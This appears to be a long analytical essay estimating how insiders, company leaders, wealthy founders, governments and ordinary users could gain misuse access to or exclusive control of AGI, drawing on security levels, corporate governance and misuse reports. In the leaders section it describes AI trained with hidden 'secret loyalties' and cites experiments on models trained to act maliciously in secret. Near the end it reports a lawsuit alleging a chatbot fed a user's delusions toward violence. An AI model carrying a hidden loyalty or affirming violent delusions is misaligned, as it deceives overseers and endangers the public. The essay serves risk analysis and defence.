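If the allegations are true, the case is a good example of an insider trying to exceed the access the job provides. It is weaker evidence of spying for a state. Senior officials spoke of foreign threats when they announced the arrest, but the charge doesn't require a link to a government, and prosecutors often cite foreign ties when they argue for keeping a defendant in custody. Overhearing executives also wouldn't give an insider control of a model.

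This allows only a rough estimate of the rate. Judging from their reported growth, OpenAI and Anthropic together have probably had about 12,000 person-years of employment since the start of 2025. One criminal case in 12,000 person-years is about 80 per million per year, or 80 times the rate for espionage. But a single case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 460 per million, and the accused has not stood trial. Rates calculated because a case has just made the news also tend to be too high.

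No insider is publicly known to have tried to use a frontier model to cause a catastrophe. By the rule of three, zero attempts in 12,000 person-years gives an upper bound of 0.025% per person per year. At that rate, the roughly 9,800 people in the two companies' latest reported headcounts would make more than two attempts a year. The lack of known attempts is therefore weak evidence that attempts are rare, and most of that evidence comes from a period when a stolen or misused model could do much less harm than an AGI could.

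### Money, grievance and loyalty

Hardly any of the known insiders wanted a catastrophe. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to the Soviet Union for money. Ding seems to have wanted his own business. Chinese media reported that the ByteDance intern was unhappy about how his team allocated its resources. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years without a salary because she sympathized with its government.

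The rate at which insiders betray their employers is therefore a poor estimate of how many would misuse AGI malevolently. It includes many people who would steal from an employer but be horrified by mass murder. It also leaves out people who have stayed loyal only because they haven't yet had a good enough reason to betray anyone. A would-be tyrant at an AI company has little reason to sell trade secrets this year if he might lose a position that could later let him control an AGI.

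Ordinary thieves still matter because they can increase other people's access. An engineer who sells weights for money may not ask what the buyer wants them for. Martin and Mercer think the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside organisation, such as a hostile state. These insiders provide the access, but any malevolent person involved may be an outsider.

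The anthrax letters of 2001 are probably the closest precedent for an insider using a dangerous technology against the public. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the sender had worked with anthrax for years and did not need to steal or invent anything, an advantage that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

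### Infiltrators, converts and leakers

The kind of infiltration keti feared on LessWrong has happened elsewhere. Cuban intelligence recruited Montes before she applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic has told investors that someone might seek a job there under a false identity to get confidential information, or that outsiders might pressure its employees to share data. Companies list many risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that anyone has tried.

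However, Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders became a threat only after they had joined. Infiltration may be more common than known cases suggest, because someone who prepared for years is presumably harder to catch than someone who acted out of anger at a manager. An AGI would also be more valuable than most secrets, and might attract people who would not have infiltrated a bank.

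If most insiders turn after joining, hiring checks will miss most of them. An employee may fall into debt, feel cheated of a promotion, or adopt extreme beliefs, as members of Aum did. For an AI company, the worrying case is a trusted engineer who passes every check and five years later adopts an ideology in which humanity deserves to suffer or disappear. No one can say how likely that is for any one person, but the chance that it happens at least once grows over thousands of people and many years.

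Some insiders break the rules because they want to prevent harm. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. According to *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (Geo News, 2026), OpenAI describes "a significant breach of trust" that goes beyond what the researchers have admitted. The researchers deny being the source of a news article about the security of OpenAI's latest model, and worry that their dismissal will discourage others from raising concerns. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. No legal action has been reported.

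Neither side's account suggests malevolence, so a count of malevolent insiders should leave the three out. Nobody has accused them of leaking weights. A leak would have raised the probability of access for many other people, whatever the motive.

### Leaders as insiders

Leaders are few, but they need the least effort to misuse a model, because a chief executive can often just ask for something that an engineer would have to take against the company's wishes.

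The formal checks on them are unusually well documented at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders will jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

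According to Mint, four of the seven founders can decide how to use those votes, and a founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock he or she holds at the time of the share sale without losing a say. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and believes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take charge only once enough founders have left.

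On paper, no single founder controls Anthropic, and a malevolent one would need the support of three others to win an ordinary vote. This protects against an open attempt to take over the company. It protects less against a secret one, because a chief executive can instruct a training team without a shareholder vote, and directors can act only on what they know.

Boards may also be unable to enforce their decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Nobody had accused him of misusing a model, but the episode showed that a board's legal authority may have little effect when employees and investors oppose it. OpenAI has since added more bodies that oversee safety. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*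 reports that the dismissed researchers addressed their open letter to the board and three of these bodies: a Safety and Security Committee, a Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. Employees can take their concerns to such bodies, but somebody has to notice a problem first.

A leader might misuse AGI without anyone noticing. Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, describe AI systems with "secret loyalties", which would behave normally while serving one person's interests. A leader could have an AGI trained with such a loyalty, and governments, armies and companies might then come to depend on it. If the AGI also helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

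In the past, a plan like this needed many helpers, and any of them could refuse or talk. Suppose 20 people have to know about it and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With three people, it is 14%. If AI systems did all the work and obeyed the leader, there would be no human helpers to report it.

AI companies are moving in that direction. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. People still decide what to build, but each is now responsible for far more code than one person can read carefully.

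Developers can also hide bad behaviour in a model. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained language models to act maliciously in secret, and later training did not fully remove the behaviour. The researchers built these models to study the problem, so the experiments don't show that a chief executive could do the same unnoticed in a company full of specialists. A leader without technical skills would need at least one capable accomplice or an AI willing to help. Other AI systems might also help to detect the hidden loyalty. The argument seems weak for the companies of 2026, which still depend on thousands of people, and stronger for a company in which an AGI has replaced most of them.

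Because there are so few leaders, a small change in the malevolent share makes a large difference to the chance that at least one is malevolent. Ten top leaders at each of five companies would be 50 people. If nearly 4% of them were above the psychopathy cutoff, as Babiak found among promising managers, the chance that at least one leader was above it would be about 87%. Babiak's sample is a weak basis for that estimate, but any leader who wanted to misuse an AGI would face far fewer obstacles than anybody else in the company.

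### What vetting can do

Ordinary vetting can establish whether applicants are who they claim to be, whether they have a criminal record, and whether debts or foreign connections might make them vulnerable to pressure. This helps against people with false identities and some thieves, but less against a malevolent person with a clean history. Because most insiders become threats after joining, employers also have to repeat the checks.

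Testing for malevolence itself is difficult because the trait is rare. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 80% of the people who have the trait and clear 90% of those who don't. If 10,000 people took it and 1.2% of them were above the psychopathy cutoff, that would be 120 people.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cutoff | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Below the cutoff | 988 | 8,892 | 9,880 |
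| Total | 1,084 | 8,916 | 10,000 |

Only 96 of the 1,084 people flagged (9%) are above the cutoff. An employer who treated everyone flagged as a psychopath would be wrong about ten times for every time they were right.

The same test could still be useful for limiting access. Of the 8,916 people it clears, 24 (0.27%) are above the cutoff, which is less than a quarter of the original rate. A company that needed only 50 people to handle its weights could choose them from this group. The company would turn away many harmless people, but they could do other work, and nobody would have to accuse them of anything.

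This assumes that people answer honestly. If those above the cutoff faked their answers well enough to cut the test's sensitivity to 20%, it would flag only 24 of the 120. Of the people it cleared, 1.1% would be above the cutoff, almost the same share as with no test. A company that trusted the result and relaxed its other precautions might then be worse off.

No current questionnaire or interview, including the PCL-R, is known to resist faking by a determined and intelligent person. Lie detectors don't solve this problem, since Ames passed two polygraphs while he was spying. Althaus and Baumann called for research on measures that people cannot manipulate.

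Colleagues who have worked with someone for years may know more about that person than any test can reveal. A pattern of bullying, lying and taking credit for other people's work is hard to hide from everyone, particularly subordinates. But people with grudges can make false accusations, and fast-growing companies have few long-standing colleagues to ask. Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as an immature field in which many customary practices have little evidence behind them. It also doesn't usually cover founders, who were there before anyone could vet them.

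### Limiting what one person can do

A company can limit a malevolent insider's access without identifying that person. It can give each employee only the access their job requires, keep records that employees can't alter, and watch for large data transfers. It can also require two people to approve any action involving the model weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had adopted this kind of two-person authorisation.

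Requiring two people to approve a request makes misuse by a malevolent insider less likely. If 1.2% of people are above the psychopathy cutoff, the chance that two people picked at random both are is 0.012 × 0.012, or about one in 7,000. At 4.5%, it is about one in 500. Both would also have to want to commit the same crime and trust each other enough to propose it. The rule gives much less protection when the second person approves requests out of habit, or when one is the other's boss.

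These controls are generally weaker against leaders, because leaders decide who gets access, who reads the records and who investigates complaints. A control that stops an engineer may not stop someone who can order an exception. The controls can restrain a leader only if at least some of them are overseen by someone the leader cannot dismiss, such as an independent trust, an outside assessor or a government.

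Secrecy can also protect a malevolent leader. Strict confidentiality rules make it harder for an engineer to sell what he knows, but also for an honest employee to tell an outsider that something is wrong. The dispute over OpenAI's three researchers is partly about where to draw the line between these two kinds of disclosure. A company that wants protection from both its staff and its leaders needs a way for employees to report suspicions outside the chain of command without revealing the weights or the secrets needed to rebuild them.

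## What access can wealth or state power obtain?

Controls that stop an engineer at a frontier AI project often fail to stop the person in charge, so a malevolent outsider would gain most by taking charge. A very rich person might found a project or try to buy one. A head of government could do either with public money, and can also use laws, spies and soldiers to gain access.

### Founding a laboratory

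*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Competing at the frontier now costs far more. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first half of 2026 and about $5 billion in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, two years would cost about $40 billion. Some of that pays for serving customers, which a newcomer wouldn't have to do at first, but a newcomer would also have no revenue.

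Forbes counted 3,028 billionaires in 2025, of whom 15 had at least $100 billion. Perhaps a few dozen had $40 billion, mostly in shares that they couldn't sell quickly without lowering the price.

A founder can also use investors' money. Anthropic's founders raised hundreds of millions of dollars to start the company in 2021, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and later merged it into SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the share sale concentrated power with Musk. His case is relevant here only because it shows that investors will pay for a frontier laboratory and leave one person in charge of it.

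The main obstacles are practical. A founder needs researchers, chips, electricity and several years, and may still fall behind. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, although it has loosened some of the rules. This makes the route harder for a Chinese founder but not for an American one. Export controls also do little about models that are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

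American regulators vet people who want to control a bank, but no authority checks the character of someone who starts an AI company. Founding one is also legal, prestigious and potentially very profitable, so the effort and danger that deter most would-be attackers hardly apply. A malevolent founder would look like any other ambitious businessman until he misused the system. The share of people with harmful wishes who try this route could therefore be much higher than the share who commit violence.

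### Buying control

Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, counting only the shares already issued, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Half the company was therefore worth about $650 billion, and at most one or two people alive have that much wealth, even on paper.

Buying shares in Anthropic would not give an investor control. The co-founders' special share outvotes all the ordinary shares together, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. Anthropic warns buyers that they cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Issuing more shares would not dilute the founders' votes. Anthropic expects the arrangement to hinder unwanted mergers and tender offers (offers made directly to shareholders), according to UA.News'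 *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which cites CNBC.

A buyer would therefore have to win over at least four of the seven co-founders and would still face the trust. Bribery looks unpromising, and threats might work better, because the seven have stakes worth nearly $150 billion in total, or about $21 billion each, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

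The company will also have defences against a takeover after the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms. If one group comes up for election each year, a hostile buyer would need to win at least two annual elections to replace a majority of the board.

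Other leading companies are similarly hard to take over. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half at Alphabet, Google's parent company. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and the board refused.

These arrangements protect whoever is already in control. If a malevolent person founded a company with the same voting structure, or a founder's character worsened, shareholders would find it as hard to remove them as a hostile buyer would. The danger is smaller at Anthropic, where no single founder has control.

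Buying in early is much cheaper. Anthropic was worth $183 billion in September 2025 (Business Standard, *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, 2025), about an eighth of its value at the share sale 14 months later. A patient buyer could take over a small laboratory for a few billion dollars or less and hope it reaches the frontier. Most won't, so this route is more like founding a company than taking over an established one.

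Governments can also block purchases. In the United States, a committee on foreign investment can review a foreign buyer's stake, including some minority stakes that come with a board seat or access to technical secrets. It can't review purchases by American buyers.

### Influence and privileged use

Investors without control might still gain influence, but they can buy few votes. One charitable fund expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic's shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, that would be about 3.6 million shares. Each co-founder's roughly 238 million ordinary shares carry 1.6% of the votes, so the fund would have about one vote in 4,000. Anthropic's strategic partners may have even less voting power, because the class of shares intended mainly for them has no general voting rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI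 Trust Fire The CEO?*.

Informal influence is harder to measure. An investor who also supplies chips or data centres can threaten to withdraw them, and a large shareholder can usually get a meeting with executives. RAND lists such pressure among the ways to steal a model, and recommends that companies defending against capable states vet their investors. Influence could help an outsider place an ally in the company or learn who has access to the weights, but it would not by itself let anyone direct the model.

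Using a model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, $1 million would buy at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. Newer models may cost more to run, but price is not the main obstacle. About 60 million people have at least $1 million in assets, so wealth gives a person little advantage here except the ability to buy more tokens.

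A large customer might negotiate fewer restrictions or arrange to run a model on its own machines. In most cases, the developer can still refuse requests, watch for abuse and close the account. AGI would make large-scale access more valuable, since a rich customer could rent the equivalent of thousands of skilled workers, but the developer's rules would still apply.

### What a thief's budget buys

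A rich person could also pay someone to steal the weights. The usual scheme for ranking such attacks comes from RAND's 2024 study, which divides them into five "operational capacity" categories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these categories. The figures are upper limits for a single operation.

| Category | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget |
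|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

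Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the categories, so a company at SL3 could probably stop an OC3 attack but not an OC4 one. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, a company would keep its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model was in use. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level.

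RAND based the scheme partly on interviews with 32 experts, who mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are useful as shared terms for discussing security, but given this disagreement, a company's claim to have reached SL4 would not prove that it could keep out a state's hackers.

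Frontier AI projects don't seem to publish ratings of themselves on this scale. The best available estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that is trying to make SL5 possible. In May 2025, she judged in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have started on parts of SL4 and others were much further behind. Her judgement was informal, but it fits what Anthropic said that month, when it tightened its security against criminals and other non-state attackers and left state-sponsored operations out of scope.

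Progress since then is hard to assess. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, sets out 262 controls that a company could introduce within six to 12 months. A company that started from nothing when the guide came out would finish between February and August 2027. Some companies have surely started already, but RAND would have had less reason to write the guide if SL3 were routine. Work on SL5 is mostly at the planning stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first revision, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for suitable buildings. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

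On RAND's scale, a billionaire is probably closer to a generously funded OC3 attacker than to an OC4 one. A billionaire could afford the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation, which is 1% of a billion-dollar fortune. But OC4 attackers also have legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and tools that a state has built up over many years, and a private buyer can't easily purchase these. A generously funded OC3 attacker is still dangerous if many laboratories have not fully reached SL3.

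Hiring criminals is also risky. keti suggested on LessWrong that a businessman could pay others to steal, extort or hack, but the commenter who proposed the 1% figure made the good point that a hacker might keep the AGI. A thief who understood its value would have little reason to hand it over for a few million dollars, and could also blackmail the buyer. The buyer might do better to bribe an employee, who already has access and may care only about the money.

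Wealth also helps after a model is stolen, because a rich buyer can pay for the computers to run it, which an ordinary thief would lack. But the stolen copy falls behind as the developer improves the original, and the developer can warn the authorities.

### Testing the 1% guess

The table compares the routes. The prices are approximate, and the numbers of people are rough guesses based on the wealth figures above.

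| Route | Price | People who could pay | What they would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a frontier laboratory | $40 billion, partly from investors | A few dozen | Control |
| Buy most of an established one | $650 billion | One or two | Shares, but no control without the founders' consent |
| Invest for influence | $300 million or more | Several thousand | Information and a hearing |
| Buy heavy use | $1 million | Tens of millions | Use under the developer's rules |
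| Bribe staff or hire thieves | $1 million to $10 million | Millions | Control of a copy, if it works |

Only founding a laboratory and stealing from one offer a realistic chance of control. The commenter in *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* gave a very rich, very corrupt businessman a 1% chance of getting hold of AGI, but didn't say by which route. keti asked what the 1% referred to, and thought the chance would be much higher if the businessman actually tried.

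Four of the 3,028 billionaires on Forbes's 2025 list (Musk, Zuckerberg, Page and Brin), or 0.13%, controlled, alone or with a partner, a company that trained frontier models. Only Musk was already one of the richest people in the world when he founded his AI company. An estimate of 1% for the chance that a randomly chosen billionaire has such control is therefore too high.

That figure is probably too low for a billionaire who tries to build a frontier laboratory. Nobody seems to have a complete list of such attempts, but even if ten very rich people had tried for each one who succeeded, the success rate would be 10%. A founder who succeeds also has a much better chance of directing the system than a thief does. Between 10% and 50% seems reasonable for the few dozen people who could afford a sustained attempt, though one or two successes are too few to give a precise figure.

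A businessman who tries to take over somebody else's AGI has far worse odds. Suppose he has a 20% chance of finding capable accomplices without being reported, they have a 20% chance of getting the weights, and there is a 25% chance that they give him a working copy he can use before anyone stops him. His chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1%. These inputs are guesses. Halving all three would give about 0.1%, and doubling them would give 8%. The commenter's figure is a fair guess for this case if it means the chance that someone who tries will succeed.

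Corruption helps a thief more than a founder, who can get control by ordinary business methods. Estimates based on the assumption that dangerous billionaires are criminals will therefore tend to leave out dangerous founders, who have a better chance of getting control.

### Governments

Governments are the best-resourced outsiders. Anthropic spends $20 billion a year on computing, which is less than 1% of national income for each of the dozen or so countries with economies larger than $2 trillion. Chips and skilled researchers are harder to get than money, and so far only the United States and China have several companies at or near the frontier.

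A government may not need its own AI programme if a frontier company operates on its territory. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritise government contracts. In February 2026 the Department of Defense threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic still refused, and instead of using the Act, the government told its agencies to stop using Claude. So a company can sometimes refuse, at least where courts can restrain the government and the government can buy from a competitor.

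A ruler who ignores the courts has stronger methods. RAND's list of possible attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state trying to steal weights in secret, and it warns that companies will be much harder to protect from intelligence services that use state power in their own country. No security level would help much if soldiers controlled the data centre and the staff obeyed them.

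Foreign governments have to rely mainly on espionage. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. The US Department of Defense alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. States can also reuse existing tools, so an additional attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. They can also try repeatedly. If each of ten independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

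No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. This is only weakly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States may also have found easier ways to get what they want.

One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Blocking suspicious accounts doesn't fully prevent this, because foreign developers also buy records of other people's conversations with the models, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*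 (2026) reports. China rejects the allegations. Even if true, they describe companies copying a competitor's product, which does not suggest malevolence. But a distilled model belongs entirely to whoever trained it, so distillation can give a government or a rich founder control of a near-frontier model at a fraction of the usual cost.

A malevolent ruler doesn't need to understand any of this. Stalin wasn't a physicist, but he had a nuclear bomb four years after the United States did. He put his security chief in charge of the project, Soviet scientists did the work, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs supplied American designs. Stalin also commanded the police, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's leaders had to hide their laboratories from them and recruit their own scientists.

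He did need people to obey him, and people sometimes refuse. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed soon after. A ruler who could replace officials and soldiers with an AGI would no longer need their obedience.

Few rulers could gain control of a frontier model. The leaders of the United States and China have legal power over frontier companies, and perhaps ten others have intelligence services that could plausibly steal a model. Whatever the share of malevolent people among politicians, the attempt rate for these leaders has to be considered separately, because their governments will probably seek advanced AI for ordinary reasons of security and prestige. A malevolent leader could therefore gain control of an AGI without ever deciding to seize one.

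## What access do criminals and ordinary users have?

A head of government or a billionaire might come to control a frontier system, but almost everyone else can only use one. By April 2026 ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million users, according to the magazine Mother Jones (2026). Some of them surely want to do great harm, and what they can do depends on the kind of access they have.

### Using, running and controlling a model

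Most people have *safeguarded use*. They have an account with a developer, whose model refuses some requests. The developer also uses automated filters called classifiers to look for dangerous conversations, and it can close the account.

A person has *unrestricted use* if they run an open-weight model, or a leaked copy of a closed one, on their own or rented machines. They can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't see what they do with it. But everyone else can run the same model, and the leading companies usually have a better one.

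*Exclusive control* means directing a frontier system before anyone else has one as capable. Apart from thieves and spies, only the people discussed in the last two sections have much chance of getting it.

Exclusive control matters most for a takeover because success depends on having more power than others. A would-be dictator who downloaded an open-weight AGI would face governments and companies that had the same system and far more computers to run it on. A LessWrong scenario by keti, in which a malicious actor ends up ruling the world, assumes that nobody else can catch up.

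Killing a large number of people doesn't require an advantage over everyone else. A new pathogen could spread even if every health ministry had the same AI as the person who released it, although the ministries might develop a vaccine sooner. Safeguarded or unrestricted use might therefore be enough to cause a pandemic or cripple a country's infrastructure. Both would be catastrophes, though less severe than extinction or permanent tyranny, and far more people could attempt them.

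### What developers catch people doing

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026.

The last figure is nearly eight times the one before it, but the number of people with bad intentions may have grown much less. Anthropic bans accounts for any breach of its terms, including using its Claude models from a country where it doesn't offer them, and it doesn't break down the bans by motive. One operator can also hold thousands of accounts. Some banned users had done nothing wrong. Of the 398,000 who appealed in the first half of 2026, about 42,000 won.

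A smaller dataset, from Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), gives more detail about what people were doing. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The dataset includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so it is not a random sample even of cyber misuse.

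Motives are clearest in companies' published case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals.

Many of the cases are about money. Hackers whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole data from companies and threatened to publish it unless the companies paid. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, and at least 25,000 people talked to them within two weeks. An earlier edition, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware.

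Other users were working for states or armed groups, or hoped to. A group that Anthropic connects to Russian intelligence spied on Ukrainian and other European officials. A team in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one, apparently without success. Some Russian freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets and detonate without anyone's approval. These people were willing to help kill, but as far as anyone can tell, they wanted their side to win a war rather than to cause a catastrophe.

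OpenAI's reports contain a similar mixture. OpenAI (2025) reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and authoritarian governments, and found that they "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds romance scams, and its *June 2026 Threat Report* adds invented American and Chinese immigrant personas used for propaganda. But OpenAI also says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

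Child sexual abuse produces many more reports than any of this. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports made to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079, most of them after software recognised already known images. These figures count reports rather than people and concern a different kind of harm from a catastrophe, but they show that serious criminals use these products despite the risk of getting caught.

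Anthropic's list of actors has no category for people who want mass death for its own sake. That is some evidence that such people are rare, or that few of them think today's models would help.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Mother Jones describes four violent attacks by people who had used ChatGPT, or are alleged to have used it:

- In January 2025 a 37-year-old soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Only he died. According to Fortune (2025), he left notes calling the explosion a "wake up call" for the country.
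- In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Chat logs indicate that the accused, who was 20, asked ChatGPT a practical question about his gun about three minutes before he opened fire.
- In May 2025 a teenage boy stabbed three girls at his school in Finland, after nearly four months of using the chatbot to prepare.
- In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then committed suicide.

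OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting, after the attacker described scenes of gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet its threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. The attacker had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooting.

None of these cases proves that a chatbot caused an attack. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a long history of disturbing behaviour, and police had once removed guns from the home. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots can speed up the move from violent thoughts to a plan, partly by offering affirmation as well as information. A lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini fed a Florida man's delusions until he was armed and close to carrying out an attack near Miami's airport. If that is true, the chatbot helped create the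 intent as well as the plan, and the number of dangerous users can grow after people start using chatbots.

Most of the known attackers resemble earlier mass shooters. An article in Mother Jones (2026) describes the Florida State suspect as lonely and suicidal in the months before the attack. People in that state are poorly suited to infiltrating an AI developer, which takes patience, but they can still open an account or download a model.

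OpenAI's referrals to the police allow a very rough estimate of how common apparent violent intent is among ChatGPT users. OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. It relaxed its criteria after Tumbler Ridge and made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That pace would mean about 800 referrals a year, or one per million users if ChatGPT has 800 million.

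One per million per year is about 80 times the American rate of public mass shooters, which was 0.012 per million. Most of the difference probably comes from false alarms and threats against particular people. One referral, for example, led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son and attack police officers, which he denies. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say how many referrals led to arrests or how many concerned particular victims. The count also depends heavily on company policy. The earlier figure was 15 to 30, and it is hard to believe that violent intent increased thirtyfold in a year.

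People who alarm the reviewers do not always become violent. Mint describes a Texan teenager who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his own school and uploaded a map of it. OpenAI did not report him, and its employees did not know of any violence he had committed since.

### What the counts miss

Open talk of violence or weapons suggests an amateur. Anthropic makes this point about biology, where a capable person can present dangerous work as medical research. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work on viruses or toxins that could help make treatments or weapons. Several of the scientists had hidden their location or kept their descriptions vague. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

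Some users may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Even if a developer read everything such a scientist typed, it would learn nothing about the intentions of the people in charge.

Developers also can't see everything users do. Mother Jones reports that more than nine million people use ChatGPT through business plans, and that OpenAI rarely examines the content on those plans. Some services keep no record of conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models for different parts of an operation, so each company sees only a fragment. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from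 WhatsApp, which suggests that OpenAI's own monitoring had not yet caught the scammers.

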